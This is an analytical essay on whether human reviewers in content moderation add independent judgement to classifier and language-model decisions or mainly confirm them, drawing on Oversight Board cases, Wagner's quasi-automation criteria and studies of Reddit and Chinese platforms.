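# Whether human review in content moderation adds independent judgement or repeats the machine's categories

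## How a post reaches a human reviewer and what independence means

Content moderation enforces an online platform's rules on what its users may post. On large platforms, software checks posts as they arrive, removes some and sends others to human reviewers, usually paid, who decide whether a post breaks a rule. Companies say these reviewers supply judgement that software does not. When Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that AI would take over more of the work, it added that AI "doesn't replace human judgment", RTÉ reported. But a reviewer who receives a post already flagged, scored and sorted may have little left to judge.

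*Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) defines the software side of moderation as systems that classify users' content by matching or prediction and lead to a decision with consequences, such as removing a post or taking down an account. Matching checks whether a file is the same as one already on record. Prediction, or classification, assesses whether something new belongs to a category such as spam or hate speech. Matching is less likely to produce a wrong removal because someone has already judged the item on record. Predictions about new posts often fail where the meaning depends on context.

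### One post, step by step

In August 2021 an Indigenous North American artist posted on Facebook a picture of a wampum belt titled "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man". Wampum belts use woven shells to record stories and agreements. The artist wrote that the belt was a response to the discovery that May of unmarked graves at a former residential school in Canada, and said they wanted to make the story known. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, later took up the case, and its account covers much of the post's route through the system. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, talked to six companies and outlined a typical process in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), which can fill in most of the remaining steps.

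At upload, software uses hashing to compare the file with databases of known material. A program turns the file into a string of data, a kind of fingerprint, and looks for that string in a table. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms generally prefer looser methods such as perceptual hashing, which fingerprints features that a person would notice and so still matches a file that has been cropped or watermarked. Matching is very fast. Gorwa and colleagues report that in the 24 hours after the 2019 Christchurch mosque attack, users tried to upload the killer's video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times, and software blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts. A photograph of a new artwork, such as the belt, has no earlier copy to match, so it would pass.

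People decide what goes into a matching bank, and software then repeats their decisions, good or bad. In its paper *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the Oversight Board describes a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a reviewer wrongly added to one of Meta's banks. Software removed copies of it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took the case.

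Most services publish a post within seconds of the matching stage. A few, such as the children's app Lego Life, have people look at everything first, which Ofcom calls relatively rare. Before or after publication, a program called a classifier scores how likely the post is to break a given rule, using statistical patterns it learned from examples that people had already sorted. Meta's systems flagged the belt as possible hate speech the day after it went up, though no user had reported it.

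If a post's score is high enough, software may remove it at once; if the score is lower but still suspicious, the post waits for a reviewer. Staff set these thresholds and can change them. Early in the Israel-Gaza conflict of 2023, Meta temporarily lowered its thresholds for posts from the region, so that software removed content even slightly likely to break certain rules. Software removed a video of a strike at the Al-Shifa hospital and rejected the user's appeal, both on the basis of a classifier score, and no person reviewed either decision. WYSU (2025) reported that Meta has since begun using language models to take some posts out of the review queue when it is "highly confident" that they break no rule. Apart from users' reports, then, reviewers receive the posts that software has neither removed nor cleared, including the belt post.

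Software also orders the review queue. Meta says publicly that its ranking weighs how likely a post is to break a rule, how fast it is spreading and how severe the harm could be. Some platforms send certain flags to a priority queue or to specialist reviewers. People choose these criteria, but software selects the post each reviewer opens next. By the time a reviewer acted on the belt post, other users had viewed it over 4,000 times.

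When the reviewer saw the post, Facebook's hate speech policy allowed people to quote hateful words to oppose them if their intent was clear. The current version, Meta's *Hateful conduct*, keeps that exception for slurs and for other people's speech, and adds: "Where intention is unclear, we may remove content." Under internal guidance in 2021, reviewers were supposed to infer intent from the content itself and not rely only on an explicit statement. So the reviewer had to judge whether the caption made the purpose of the title clear. They decided the post was hate speech and removed it the same day.

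A decision of this kind also serves as a label in training data. In a case about a post on Abdullah Öcalan, the imprisoned founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, Facebook had misplaced internal guidance from 2017, which led to wrong removals. The Oversight Board asked the company to keep those errors out of its classifiers' training data. Quality checks are supposed to catch such mistakes sooner. Meta routinely measures the accuracy of its hate speech enforcement, but the Oversight Board noted that it did not separately measure how well it tells banned speech from permitted speech, the distinction the belt case depended on.

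The artist appealed, and a second reviewer also found the post to be hate speech. Meta called the removal an "enforcement error" and restored the picture only after the Board had selected the case, and it could give no specific reason why two people had made the same mistake. The Board asked Meta to study whether reviewers are more accurate when they know they are conducting a second review of a contested decision. In other cases, the Board persuaded Meta to let users explain themselves when they appeal. In February 2024 Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals. Eight in ten of those appealing used the new option, and one in five of the users who did so said they had meant to raise awareness.

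### When a language model does the reviewing

The classifier that flagged the belt has an older design. Policy staff write guidelines, annotators (people who label examples) apply them to thousands of posts, and engineers train a program on the result. The program learns the rule only through those examples. A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text and can follow written instructions, so the platform can skip the labelling and put the rule itself into the instructions. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) named this approach in *Policy-as-Prompt* and described it from inside Spotify.

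*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a formal version. The input *q* joins an instruction, the policy *P* and the content *C*, which can include the account's name, biography and stated country. The model estimates the probability, given *q*, that *C* violates *P* (written *y* = 1). It outputs a verdict (violation or not), the probability attached to that verdict, and a written rationale.

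This could make a difference for the belt, because a language model can receive the exception for condemnation in the same prompt as the artist's caption, whereas a trained classifier can learn the exception only from the examples of permitted quotation that its annotators happened to label. It could also affect the reviewer. If the platform shows the rationale on the reviewer's screen, the reviewer sees an argument for the score, written in the vocabulary of the rule, instead of the score alone.

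Palla and colleagues are cautious about how faithfully a prompt conveys a policy rule. Changing paragraphs to bullet points or altering punctuation can noticeably shift the model's output, and there is no large set of labelled examples to even out these effects. Staff often check whether a prompt conveys the policy's meaning by comparing the model's decisions with labels from people, which makes human judgement the standard for assessing the model. Human judgement may also be part of the model's training. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that language models have replaced half of Meta's human review requests, and that the company trained them in part on reviewers' past decisions in appeals.

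### Which people, and at what point

Paid reviewers work for the platform or, very often, for a contractor. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of Meta's contractors. Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn point out in *Inside content moderation* that companies place much of this work in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, while the guidelines and algorithms come largely from the Global North. Reviewers apply detailed internal instructions, with definitions and exceptions that the platform may never publish, and can pass hard cases to someone more senior.

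On Reddit, volunteer moderators run individual communities and enforce each community's own rules, though the platform's general rules take precedence. Reports that a post breaks a community rule go only to these volunteers, while reports that it breaks a general rule also go to Reddit's employees.

Policy staff write the rules that paid reviewers apply, and may interpret them more freely. In the Knin cartoon case, for example, Croatian-speaking reviewers decided about 40 times that the cartoon broke no rule, and none of them escalated it, according to the Oversight Board. When the Board chose the case for full review, Meta's policy team reassessed the post, concluded that it complied with the letter of the hate speech policy but violated its spirit, and removed it.

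Human reviewers can enter the process at several points, and what they can contribute depends on when they do. A reviewer may see a post before any removal, when only software has flagged it, as happened with the belt.

A user's report can also bring a post to a human reviewer, but reviewers may disagree about the same post. The Oversight Board describes an Instagram post displaying Arabic slurs that went through five reviews. One reviewer left it up after a report, a different one removed it after another report, a third restored it on appeal, a fourth removed it after a further report, and a fifth upheld that removal. All five were fluent in Arabic. If reviewers disagree this much, a single override of the machine's decision is weak evidence that the machine was wrong. A report also doesn't guarantee human review. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation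 of hate speech* describes a Holocaust-denial post that users reported six times; Meta's systems handled some of those reports, and the company rejected an appeal automatically.

On appeal, the reviewer examines a decision that a person or an automated system has already made, sometimes with an explanation from the user that wasn't available the first time.

Annotators who label training data come in earlier than any of these. Their labels don't determine what happens to the post, but they influence later decisions on similar posts. Reviewers and a classifier may therefore agree because the classifier has learned to reproduce reviewers' judgements, not because reviewers follow the classifier.

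Many systems use people only at this early stage. In 2020, Gorwa and colleagues tabulated six well-known systems and listed takedown decisions on flagged posts as part of the human role in only one, Facebook's classifiers for toxic speech. In the other five, people supplied the material to match, or labelled examples and set parameters, so a platform can truthfully say that all six involve humans.

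### Three senses of independence

To ask whether reviewers judge independently is to ask at least three questions, and the belt gets a different answer to each.

*Independence of influence* means that the reviewer would have decided the same way without seeing the machine's verdict (the category, score or recommended action that software attaches to the post). We cannot tell from the outcome whether the first reviewer would have removed the belt without seeing a verdict. A reviewer who deferred to the flag would have removed it, and so would one who ignored the flag but read no further than the words "Kill the Indian". Hiding the score would not entirely settle the matter either, because reviewers on most platforms see only posts that software has flagged or users have reported, so they know that any post in the queue is under suspicion.

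*Independence of error* means that the reviewer and the machine tend to be wrong about different posts. Suppose a classifier and a reviewer separately judge the same 1,000 posts, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 10 posts, and the reviewer will catch about 90 of the classifier's mistakes. If they are wrong about the same 100 posts, the reviewer will catch none, even though neither influenced the other. In the belt case, the software and two reviewers erred in the same direction. One case cannot establish a tendency, but a plausible mechanism is that the reviewer may lack the same information as the software. Gorwa and colleagues observe that crude classifiers flag slurs that members of a group are reclaiming, and pass them to reviewers who usually cannot tell whether the speaker belongs to the group.

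"Wrong" also needs a standard, which in practice is usually the platform's own rule. *Independence of category* means that the reviewer can reach or report a judgement that the category scheme (the platform's fixed list of violations and their definitions) does not provide for. The belt case did not require this, because the scheme already had an exception for quoting hatred in order to condemn it, and a reviewer only had to apply it. The exception does not cover slurs in paid advertisements, because Meta's *Hateful Conduct* rules for advertisers forbid them "in any context". A reviewer might understand that an advertiser quoted a slur to condemn it and still have no permitted way to act on that understanding.

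A Kenyan case shows the same limit. In January 2024 Meta added the word "tugeges" to its list of slurs, as an insult to Kikuyu people. Its software later removed a comment containing the word, and a reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. In July 2025, after questions from the Oversight Board, Meta took the word off the list and restored the comment. Even a reviewer who knew Kenyan politics well and had never seen a score would have had to work from a list that treated the word as a slur, without the authority to change it.

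A reviewer can also have one kind of independence without another. Someone who has learned that the classifier mishandles quotations may read flagged quotations with special care, so the machine's verdict influences them, but their errors fall on different posts from the machine's. A volunteer moderator who writes a community's rules has wide independence of category but may still accept every flag from an automated tool. Gorwa and colleagues argue that even a perfectly "accurate" classifier of toxic speech would affect groups unequally, because it has to apply one definition of offence over others, and that smooth automation can hide that choice from public dispute. A perfectly accurate reviewer working from the same definition would have the same effect, so accuracy is not a substitute for independence of category.

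Three views of human review differ in which of these senses they emphasise. On the first, reviewers add judgement that the machine lacks, because they can recognise context, intention and changing usage. On the second, reviewers mostly confirm the machine's decisions, because its verdict and their working conditions leave them little room to decide otherwise. On the third, people and machines share one set of categories, so even a reviewer who disagrees with the machine does so in terms set by the platform.

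## The view that reviewers add judgement the machine lacks

People who take this view accept that software does most of the sorting. Their claim is about the posts that reach a person, and it rests on four premises:

1. Whether a post breaks a rule often depends on what it means, and that depends on who wrote it, for whom and why.
2. A classifier has only the part of this context that someone has supplied to it as data.
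3. Reviewers can draw on more, because they speak the language, follow the news and know how people joke with and insult each other.
4. Reviewers can act on what they notice, including by deciding against the software.

If all four are true, reviewers and software will tend to be wrong about different posts, and reviewers will catch some of the software's mistakes. So for the view to hold, reviewers' errors must be independent of the software's, though the software can still have some influence on reviewers.

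### Where software falls short

Gillespie (2018), in *Custodians of the Internet*, a book on how platforms police what users post, doubts that software can judge posts alone, partly because classifiers try to make "a meaningful distinction without understanding meaning". A program cannot measure what an author intended, so it measures a proxy, Gillespie's term for something that often accompanies the offence. Early nudity detectors looked for large, unbroken areas of skin-coloured pixels, and sunsets confused them. Later versions became much better at finding naked bodies, but detecting nudity is not enough for a platform that wants to ban pornography, since some pornography shows no nudity and plenty of nudity is not pornographic.

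The best detector of the time found 94% of nude images and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, according to its developers. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 uploaded images show nudity. The detector would find 940 of them but also flag 4,950 images without nudity, so more than four in five of its flags would be wrong. Somebody has to look at the flagged images, and even a correct flag doesn't show whether an image is pornography or art.

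A proxy can also change the rule. Gillespie warns that a platform may be tempted to ban all nudity because its software can detect it. Twitter's engineers noticed that much of the harassment users reported looked like spam, in that it came as rapid, repeated messages from new accounts with few followers. Gillespie suggests that being able to detect this pattern gave the company false assurance while other kinds of harassment continued.

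Gillespie's other reason is that a classifier learns from past judgements. Engineers grade it by how well it reproduces those judgements, so it carries old assumptions forward, and it has no examples of slurs or tactics that appeared after engineers collected the training data. People have to judge those cases first. Gillespie doubts that this human labour will ever go away and writes that "it can only be shifted around".

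Part of this argument is dated, because Gillespie was writing about programs that worked on pixels and word patterns. Language models weaken both of his reasons, since they read a written rule alongside the post instead of learning it only from past decisions. By 2024, people who had written platforms' rules were trying out such models. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a talk by Dave Willner, who had worked on policy at several technology companies, records that he was learning to moderate with them alongside Samidh Chakrabarti, the former head of civic integrity at Meta. Gillespie's narrower point still holds. A model has only the data that someone gives it, and that data may not include the fact that settles a case, such as whether the speaker belongs to the group a slur targets.

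### What reviewers know

The case for human review depends on reviewers having something the software lacks. Sylvain's *Recovering Tech's Humanity* (2019) cites Sarah T. Roberts's *Behind the Screen* for the claim that filters suit some moderation work, but most of it needs people who use high-level cognitive functions. The Berlin research institute HIIG notes that leaving the routine sorting to software should in theory give people more time for hard decisions. Stenzel and colleagues add that the posts left for people are often the most distressing as well as the most complex.

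Katzenbach, Pentzold and Viejo Otero (2024), in *Smoothing Out Smart Tech's Rough Edges*, asked reviewers how they make these decisions. In 2021 and 2022 they held seven in-depth interviews and a focus group with reviewers aged 23 to 37, many of them Spanish speakers. They compared the results with observations of self-service checkouts in two German supermarkets, where shoppers and clerks regularly had to step in when the machines made errors. They call this kind of help the "human fix" and argue that it is a permanent part of automation, even as the machines improve.

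Software needs human help, they argue, because a post alone doesn't show its context or the user's intention. A reviewer has to work out why the user uploaded it. Interviewees often did this together. One reviewer, given the pseudonym Ana, said that although she is Spanish, she doesn't understand a lot of Latin American slang and might ask a colleague. Others described discussing Mexican slang, Iranian music and regional Spanish words before making a decision. When asked what the job required, a reviewer given the pseudonym Raul said "nothing" except the language. Katzenbach and colleagues reply that reviewers' cultural and political knowledge kept the system working, though employers neither recognised it as expertise nor paid for it.

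One interviewee, Joseph, saw moderation run without reviewers during the pandemic, when his employer sent staff home with no way to work and software made the decisions. When the staff returned, they found a huge number of reports from users who did not understand why their pictures and comments had been removed. Joseph said of the users, "They were right." This is close to an ideal test, in which the reviewers are absent and everything else stays the same. But it is one man's recollection, with no count of wrong removals, and reports would also have piled up because nobody was there to answer them.

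The interviews make it plausible that reviewers have knowledge the software lacks. They do not show how often a conversation about slang changed a decision, or whether the new decision was better.

### Care as part of the work

In *Re-humanizing the platform* (2020), Ruckenstein and Turunen argue that moderators should do more than make correct decisions. They contrast a "logic of choice" with a "logic of care". Qinglai He, whose dissertation *Online Platform Policy and User Engagement* (2021) draws on the article, explains the logic of choice as corrective work, such as removing inappropriate posts. The logic of care is supportive work, in which moderators explain the rules to people and suggest what they could do differently. *Content Moderation* (2022), a blog post about the article, describes care as a continuing effort to improve a platform's culture, which includes addressing disorder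 that is not illegal or improper.

A moderator who may only choose between "remove" and "keep" gives the same kind of answer as a classifier, though perhaps a more accurate one. If moderators can write to users, explain removals and suggest other ways to make the point, they can respond to things that the category scheme doesn't cover. This makes them modestly independent of the machine's categories, but it depends on the platform giving them a way to reach users.

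Some organisations give their moderators a role that calls for judgement. King's College London's *Uncovering the highly skilled emotional work of content moderators* (2025) reports on Care Opinion, a British non-profit site where patients review healthcare services. Its moderators have to manage distressing material while staying engaged enough to protect vulnerable users, which the researchers call highly skilled work.

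Sharma, in *Click-work as Care Work*, extends the idea of care to outsourced reviewers because they maintain and repair the digital world for everyone else. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it gives less support to the argument that reviewers add judgement. A reviewer who confirmed every flag would also keep a platform habitable, and so would count as caring in Sharma's sense without judging anything.

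### Discretion on Chinese platforms

Two studies by Lu Zhao and Ruichen Zhang examine whether paid reviewers can act on their judgement. In *Unpacking platform governance through meaningful human agency*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) analysed qualitative data from leading Chinese platforms using grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from the data instead of testing an existing one. They conclude that reviewers have "bounded discretion", meaning that they choose between outcomes, but within limits set by the many institutions and interests around them. Zhao and Zhang do not present this discretion as purely an improvement, because human inconsistency becomes part of how the platform governs and makes its decisions even harder for outsiders to understand.

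The second study, *Human–algorithm interactions in platform governance* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026), draws on observation and staff interviews at three Chinese "super platforms", companies that offer a wide range of services. Reviewers there answer to both the government, which puts social and political security first, and the company, which wants traffic and revenue. If a reviewer leaves a risky post up, the authorities may punish the platform, and if the reviewer blocks a harmless one, the company loses business.

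The platforms deal with this conflict in stages. They train their algorithms to be overly rigid in the first screening, which satisfies the government's requirements. Reviewers then assess the algorithms' decisions more flexibly, which protects the company's commercial interests. When reviewers correct the software, staff use the corrections to adjust the models and the written manuals, so one reviewer's judgement can affect how the platform treats later posts.

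This is good evidence that some paid reviewers can overrule software, because the process depends on their doing so, but it is weaker evidence that they understand things the software could not. The company made the first screening stricter than it wanted the final result to be, and could presumably have made it looser. At least some of the overrides therefore correct for strictness that the company added on purpose.

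Zhao and Zhang also found that the algorithms influence the reviewers. Reviewers arrive with different preferences, some favouring security and others business. Working with the algorithms nudges them towards a shared understanding of both demands, which the researchers say makes the organisation more coherent.

Supporters of human review can cite this finding because reviewers learn to weigh a consideration they might have neglected, and Zhao and Zhang connect the process with more accurate decisions. Critics can cite it as evidence that software leads reviewers to think alike. If reviewers adapt to the models while staff adjust the models to match the reviewers' corrections, the two may come to make the same mistakes, and their agreement will be weak evidence that either is right. Deciding between these readings would require comparing reviewers' decisions with an outside standard before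 and after they worked with the algorithms. "Accurate" here seems to mean that a decision satisfies both the government and the company, a test that a user might not accept.

A reviewer using the pseudonym Chen Lijia described the work differently in an interview that the China Media Project translated. In 2020 he joined the moderation team of a Chinese internet company with more than a billion users, where his work included deleting sensitive political posts. "We're just tools," he said. One interview is weaker evidence than fieldwork at three companies, but the two accounts may describe different parts of the job. Reviewers could have fairly wide discretion over commercial questions and almost none where the state has a firm view.

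### What Reddit's volunteers did with the time

He, Hong and Raghu (2025), in *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation*, studied 156 Reddit communities run by volunteer moderators. After a community adopted a bot to take over part of the moderation, its volunteers did 20.9% more policing, particularly of rules that call for subjective judgement. In larger communities, they also gave users more explanations and suggestions. Volunteers also became more likely to stay on as moderators.

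Qinglai He's dissertation contains an earlier version of the study and explains its method. The bot was AutoModerator, which dates from 2012. Volunteers write simple instructions for it, for example to block links to certain websites or posts from users with a low reputation, and it leaves a public comment when it acts. The 156 communities began using it at different times in 2013 and 2014, so she could compare communities that already had the bot with those that did not yet, while controlling for lasting differences between communities and for changes across the whole site.

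To find out what the volunteers were doing, she then had two graduate students label 1,017 of the volunteers' public comments as policing, explanation, suggestion or casual talk. A language model trained on those labels sorted the rest. The first three labels could overlap, since a moderator may remove a post and explain why in the same comment.

In this earlier version, policing rose by 20.2% and explanations by 14.9%, though the second figure is statistically less certain. After the bot arrived, volunteers made 14.9% fewer suggestions in smaller communities and 29.4% more in larger ones. Explanations and suggestions increased mostly in the first few months, and only the increase in policing lasted.

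Communities may have adopted the bot when they already planned to moderate more strictly, which would produce the same pattern. Fifteen moderators were interviewed to check for this. They said that their work stayed voluntary throughout and that they had no particular agenda. One said the bot left more time for reviewing the constant stream of posts.

In an interview with Becker (2022), in *Man or Machine*, she described moderating r/dataisbeautiful, a community for charts and graphics. Its first rule was that submissions must be of high quality, and the moderators mostly did not use bots to enforce it because quality is so hard to quantify.

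The Reddit study supports the idea of a useful division of labour, in which software handles mechanical violations and people spend more effort on rules that need interpretation. It offers less evidence about reviewers who check a machine's verdicts. AutoModerator and the volunteers generally dealt with different posts, so the results do not show whether volunteers would have agreed with a machine's score if they had seen it. The researchers also counted comments, which measure activity and not whether a decision was right.

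AutoModerator followed fixed instructions and could not have applied a rule about quality, so people had to do that work. Language models can now at least attempt it. If a community used one to apply its subjective rules, volunteers might do less of the interpretive work that increased in 2013 and 2014.

### Whether some judgements should stay human

The arguments so far value human judgement because software falls short. Gillespie also makes an argument that would still apply if software improved. In his 2020 article *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, he observes that platforms use their enormous size to justify automation. Even if automation worked, he writes, "it is not clear that we should" rely on it. Katzenbach and colleagues quote his alternative, which is to design machine-learning tools "to support human teams rather than supplant them".

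*Custodians of the Internet* gives some of the reasons for this view. People disagree about what is offensive, sometimes without either side being mistaken. One viewer may celebrate a naked body that another finds indecent. More training data cannot settle such disagreements, because there is no agreed answer to record. A classifier still applies one answer to everyone, and Gillespie expects that answer to become harder to change as platforms come to depend on it.

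Gillespie also distinguishes scattered errors from systematic ones. Software that occasionally mistakes a baby photo for pornography is a nuisance to the users affected, but software that recognises white faces better than black ones, because its training images contained more white faces, repeatedly fails the same people. He calls the systematic kind a public problem about representation and equity, which a good average score can hide.

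Gillespie grants that human reviewers can have biases just as persistent and hard to see as a machine's, so his argument cannot rest on people being fairer. Its stronger basis is that a community's standards are open to dispute and keep changing, so people should continue to debate them instead of leaving a program to apply an old agreement.

On that basis, though, the argument applies most directly to the people who set the standard. A reviewer who applies a finished rule to one post after another takes no part in that dispute, however careful each decision is. The argument extends to reviewers only if they can tell policy staff when a rule gives a bad result, and policy staff will listen. Among the cases here, the Chinese platforms come closest to this, because corrections lead to changes in the manuals. But those manuals serve the government and the company, and the public has no obvious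 part in writing them.

### Whether the evidence carries over to outsourced review

Much of this evidence comes from places that give people unusual discretion. Reddit's volunteers enforce rules that their own communities wrote, and can stop when they like. Care Opinion is a non-profit with a strong ethos of social service. An outsourced reviewer, by contrast, applies another company's rules quickly and under supervision. A member of Facebook's content policy team told Gillespie "it's not a courtroom. It's UPS," comparing the company's process to a parcel service.

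The interviews by Katzenbach and colleagues provide a partial answer, because they come from ordinary commercial moderation. The reviewers earned the minimum wage and worked through queues in company software, but they still drew on what they and their colleagues knew about slang and politics. So reviewers do not need a special setting to notice context. However, in the same office, the posts that called for the most judgement went to people with more authority. Everyone worked on a general queue, while the most complicated or high-profile posts went into a protected queue for team leaders or senior people from the client company.

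The objection therefore does little to weaken the premise that reviewers can understand more than the software does, but it does much more to weaken the premise that they can act on that understanding. In 2016, for example, Facebook removed a Norwegian journalist's post containing "The Terror of War", Nick Ut's photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Press coverage treated the removal as thoughtless or even automatic, but Gillespie writes that a paid reviewer almost certainly made the decision, though software or a user may have flagged the post first. Facebook already had a policy on the photograph. According to Reuters, trainers had used it to teach reviewers what to remove and told them that it broke the rules despite its historical significance. A reviewer who recognised the picture and understood why the journalist had posted it would still have had instructions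 to take it down. Facebook restored it more than a week later, after worldwide criticism.

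## The view that reviewers confirm decisions already made

The reviewer who removed "The Terror of War" was following an instruction someone else had written. The second view holds that this is normal for the job, and that software narrows the reviewer's part further because most of the deciding is over by the time a reviewer opens a post. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Ben Wagner (2019) calls this kind of system quasi-automated, meaning that it runs automatically except for a person included to rubber-stamp the results.

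### Wagner's argument

A common recommendation for protecting people's rights is to keep a "human in the loop", so that someone takes part before an automated system acts. Wagner doubts that this is enough. The law usually requires a driver in a self-driving car, for example, but studies he cites found that drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too slow for most emergencies. Wagner concludes that the driver is there to reassure the public and to be liable for an accident.

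Wagner's second example is border police who receive estimates from software of which passengers may be criminals. Officers can in theory ignore an estimate. After talking to people who know the work, Wagner thinks it highly unlikely that they would, partly because each search also tests the software's predictions. Some officers can adjust the software later, but this doesn't help the passenger they have just searched.

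He then turns to how Facebook chose which posts reviewers saw. The choice depended on how many users had complained about a post, what they had complained about and how urgent the company considered it. It also depended on whether the media were covering the case and whether the complaint came from someone with special standing, such as a judge. According to anecdotal reports, dozens of users had to complain before any person looked at a post, except in urgent cases such as self-harm. So software had already selected the posts that deserved attention before reviewers saw them, and reviewers had no say in the rest.

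Reviewers had only a few seconds for each item, and the pay was too low to attract people with legal or technical qualifications. Wagner writes that they "barely have time to make a meaningful decision". He adds that another algorithm then checked their answers for validity and consistency.

Wagner concludes from these steps that reviewers are coding a large data set, which he considers very different from deciding what may appear on Facebook. In research, coding means sorting material into categories fixed in advance, as when an assistant marks a thousand newspaper articles "for" or "against" a policy. A reviewer who marks images "stay" or "go" produces the same kind of data.

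Wagner says Facebook employs human reviewers partly because they do things that software cannot yet do. But he suggests that much of their work serves to give the impression that users and staff have real power over the outcome.

### Seven criteria and two jobs

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. The table applies them to two hypothetical moderators on the same platform. One works on the general queue for a contractor. The other is an employee on an escalation team, which handles the hard or high-profile posts that reviewers refer to it. The details are invented, but the contract moderator's working day resembles the one described in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (Gupta, Thomas and Chatterjee, 2025), with vague training, seconds to decide and a target of at least 95% accuracy.

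| Criterion | What suggests quasi-automation | Outsourced reviewer | Escalation specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The person has little time for the task | Has seconds for most posts | Can spend an afternoon on one post |
| Qualification | The person is poorly qualified for it | Speaks the language and took a short course on the rules | Knows the region's politics and why staff wrote the rule |
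| Liability | The person bears heavy legal liability if the system fails | Has none, though a low accuracy score could cost them the job | Has none |
| Support | The person gets little psychological or other help | Can see a counsellor, but falls behind on the queue | Can see a counsellor and take a break from distressing cases |
| Adaptation | The person must adapt to the system | Takes the next post and picks an answer from a menu | Chooses what to work on and asks engineers for data |
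| Information | The person lacks relevant facts | Sees the post and some comments | Sees the account's history and can call a local expert |
| Agency | The person cannot change the result, or hardly ever does | May reject a flag but almost never does | Often reverses earlier decisions and can challenge the rule |

Six of the seven criteria suggest that the outsourced reviewer's work is quasi-automated, while none suggests this about the specialist's. The company could truthfully say that people review its difficult decisions, but a user still wouldn't know whether an outsourced reviewer or a specialist had reviewed theirs.

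Specialists' freedom also depends on reviewers. If reviewers do not escalate hard posts, as happened with the Knin cartoon, even a well-qualified escalation team may rarely see them.

Wagner says which way each criterion counts, but he sets no cut-offs or weights, so we can't use his list to decide whether 15 seconds with all the relevant facts is better than ten minutes without them. The liability criterion identifies people whom a court can blame when a machine fails, which suits the driver of a self-driving car better than an anonymous reviewer. Support matters for the reviewer's health, but a well-supported reviewer can still approve every flag.

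Wagner's agency criterion comes closest to addressing whether reviewers judge for themselves. He wants reviewers to have the authority to change a decision and to use it regularly, and he treats very rare disagreement as a warning sign. But a careful reviewer would also rarely disagree with software that was usually right, so a high agreement rate does not by itself show that reviewers are only confirming the software's decisions.

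Reviewers may have some influence beyond individual posts. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* mentions a tool they can use to give feedback on policy. Whether this amounts to agency depends on how often policy staff change a rule in response.

### What computers did to officials' discretion

Scholars of public administration debated a similar problem well before Wagner. In 1980 Michael Lipsky described "street-level bureaucrats", public employees such as police officers and welfare workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion. He argued that the routines and shortcuts they develop under pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If reviewers are like these officials, they help make platform policy whenever they interpret a rule.

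Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that computers had taken this power away from officials in some large agencies. One of their cases is the Dutch student grant system, where officials once knew many students personally and could set grants largely as they saw fit. The head of the department saw one student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. Officials could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

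The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating each step forced staff to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept it. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student objected.

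Bovens and Zouridis call the intermediate stage a screen-level bureaucracy. In the final stage, a system-level bureaucracy, people handle individual cases only when citizens complain or need help. Discretion moves to the system's designers, because they choose how to define vague terms and turn the law into decision trees.

The official with the button closely resembles Wagner's reviewer, and the system designers resemble the platform staff who write policies and set thresholds. The comparison adds to Wagner's argument by suggesting that if reviewers have lost discretion, these staff may have gained it, and they now decide thousands of cases at once. The loss is not always bad. A student with a car might reasonably prefer the computer, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them.

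Later studies complicated this account. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), which reviews them, reports that inspectors behaved strategically to protect their discretion from new technology. In two Dutch cases, researchers found that front-line staff still interpreted rules, but less visibly. Officials could also influence a result by how they entered information. Content reviewers probably have less room for this, because a post arrives complete and they have no form to fill in.

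Zouridis and colleagues also describe an arrangement that looks more like a modern review queue than the button does. In 2014 a computer made 77% of decisions on Dutch child benefit. Civil servants decided the remaining cases, which software had tagged as possible fraud or which had an international element and lacked data. The computer had not decided these cases, so the officials had no finished decision to approve, although a fraud tag may have made them suspicious.

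The comparison fits some moderation rules better than others. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large agencies that process thousands of cases under legal rules, and noted that if-then rules are much easier to automate than rules that require an official to weigh interests. A Dutch driver who exceeds the speed limit by 15 kilometres an hour gets a fixed fine, whatever the circumstances. Some bans on nudity can be applied in almost the same way, but a hate speech rule that depends on the speaker's purpose can't.

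Software may also do the interpreting. In *Street-Level Algorithms*, Alkhatib and Bernstein apply Lipsky's theory to programs that must make inferences in new situations where neither the policy nor the training data readily applies. The program then fills the role of the front-line official, and the reviewer is more like the supervisor who signs off on its work.

### Custodians on Douyin

In *Regulation by users*, Qiu and Luo (2026) studied moderators who would probably reject Wagner's description of their role. They observed and interviewed volunteers on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, who saw themselves as the platform's custodians. Qiu and Luo found that Douyin gave the volunteers small tasks in a system coordinated by algorithms. The platform selected and deployed them through three stages of algorithmic control, which managed risk, sorted content and annotated data. The researchers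 call this work "regulabour", short for regulatory labour, because it creates value for the platform without adequate recognition or pay.

Wagner thought that reviewers' presence gave the public an impression of human agency. Moderators on Douyin seem to have the same impression of their own role. This is a reason to be cautious about interviews in general, since moderators can sincerely say they are in charge when they have little influence over the result.

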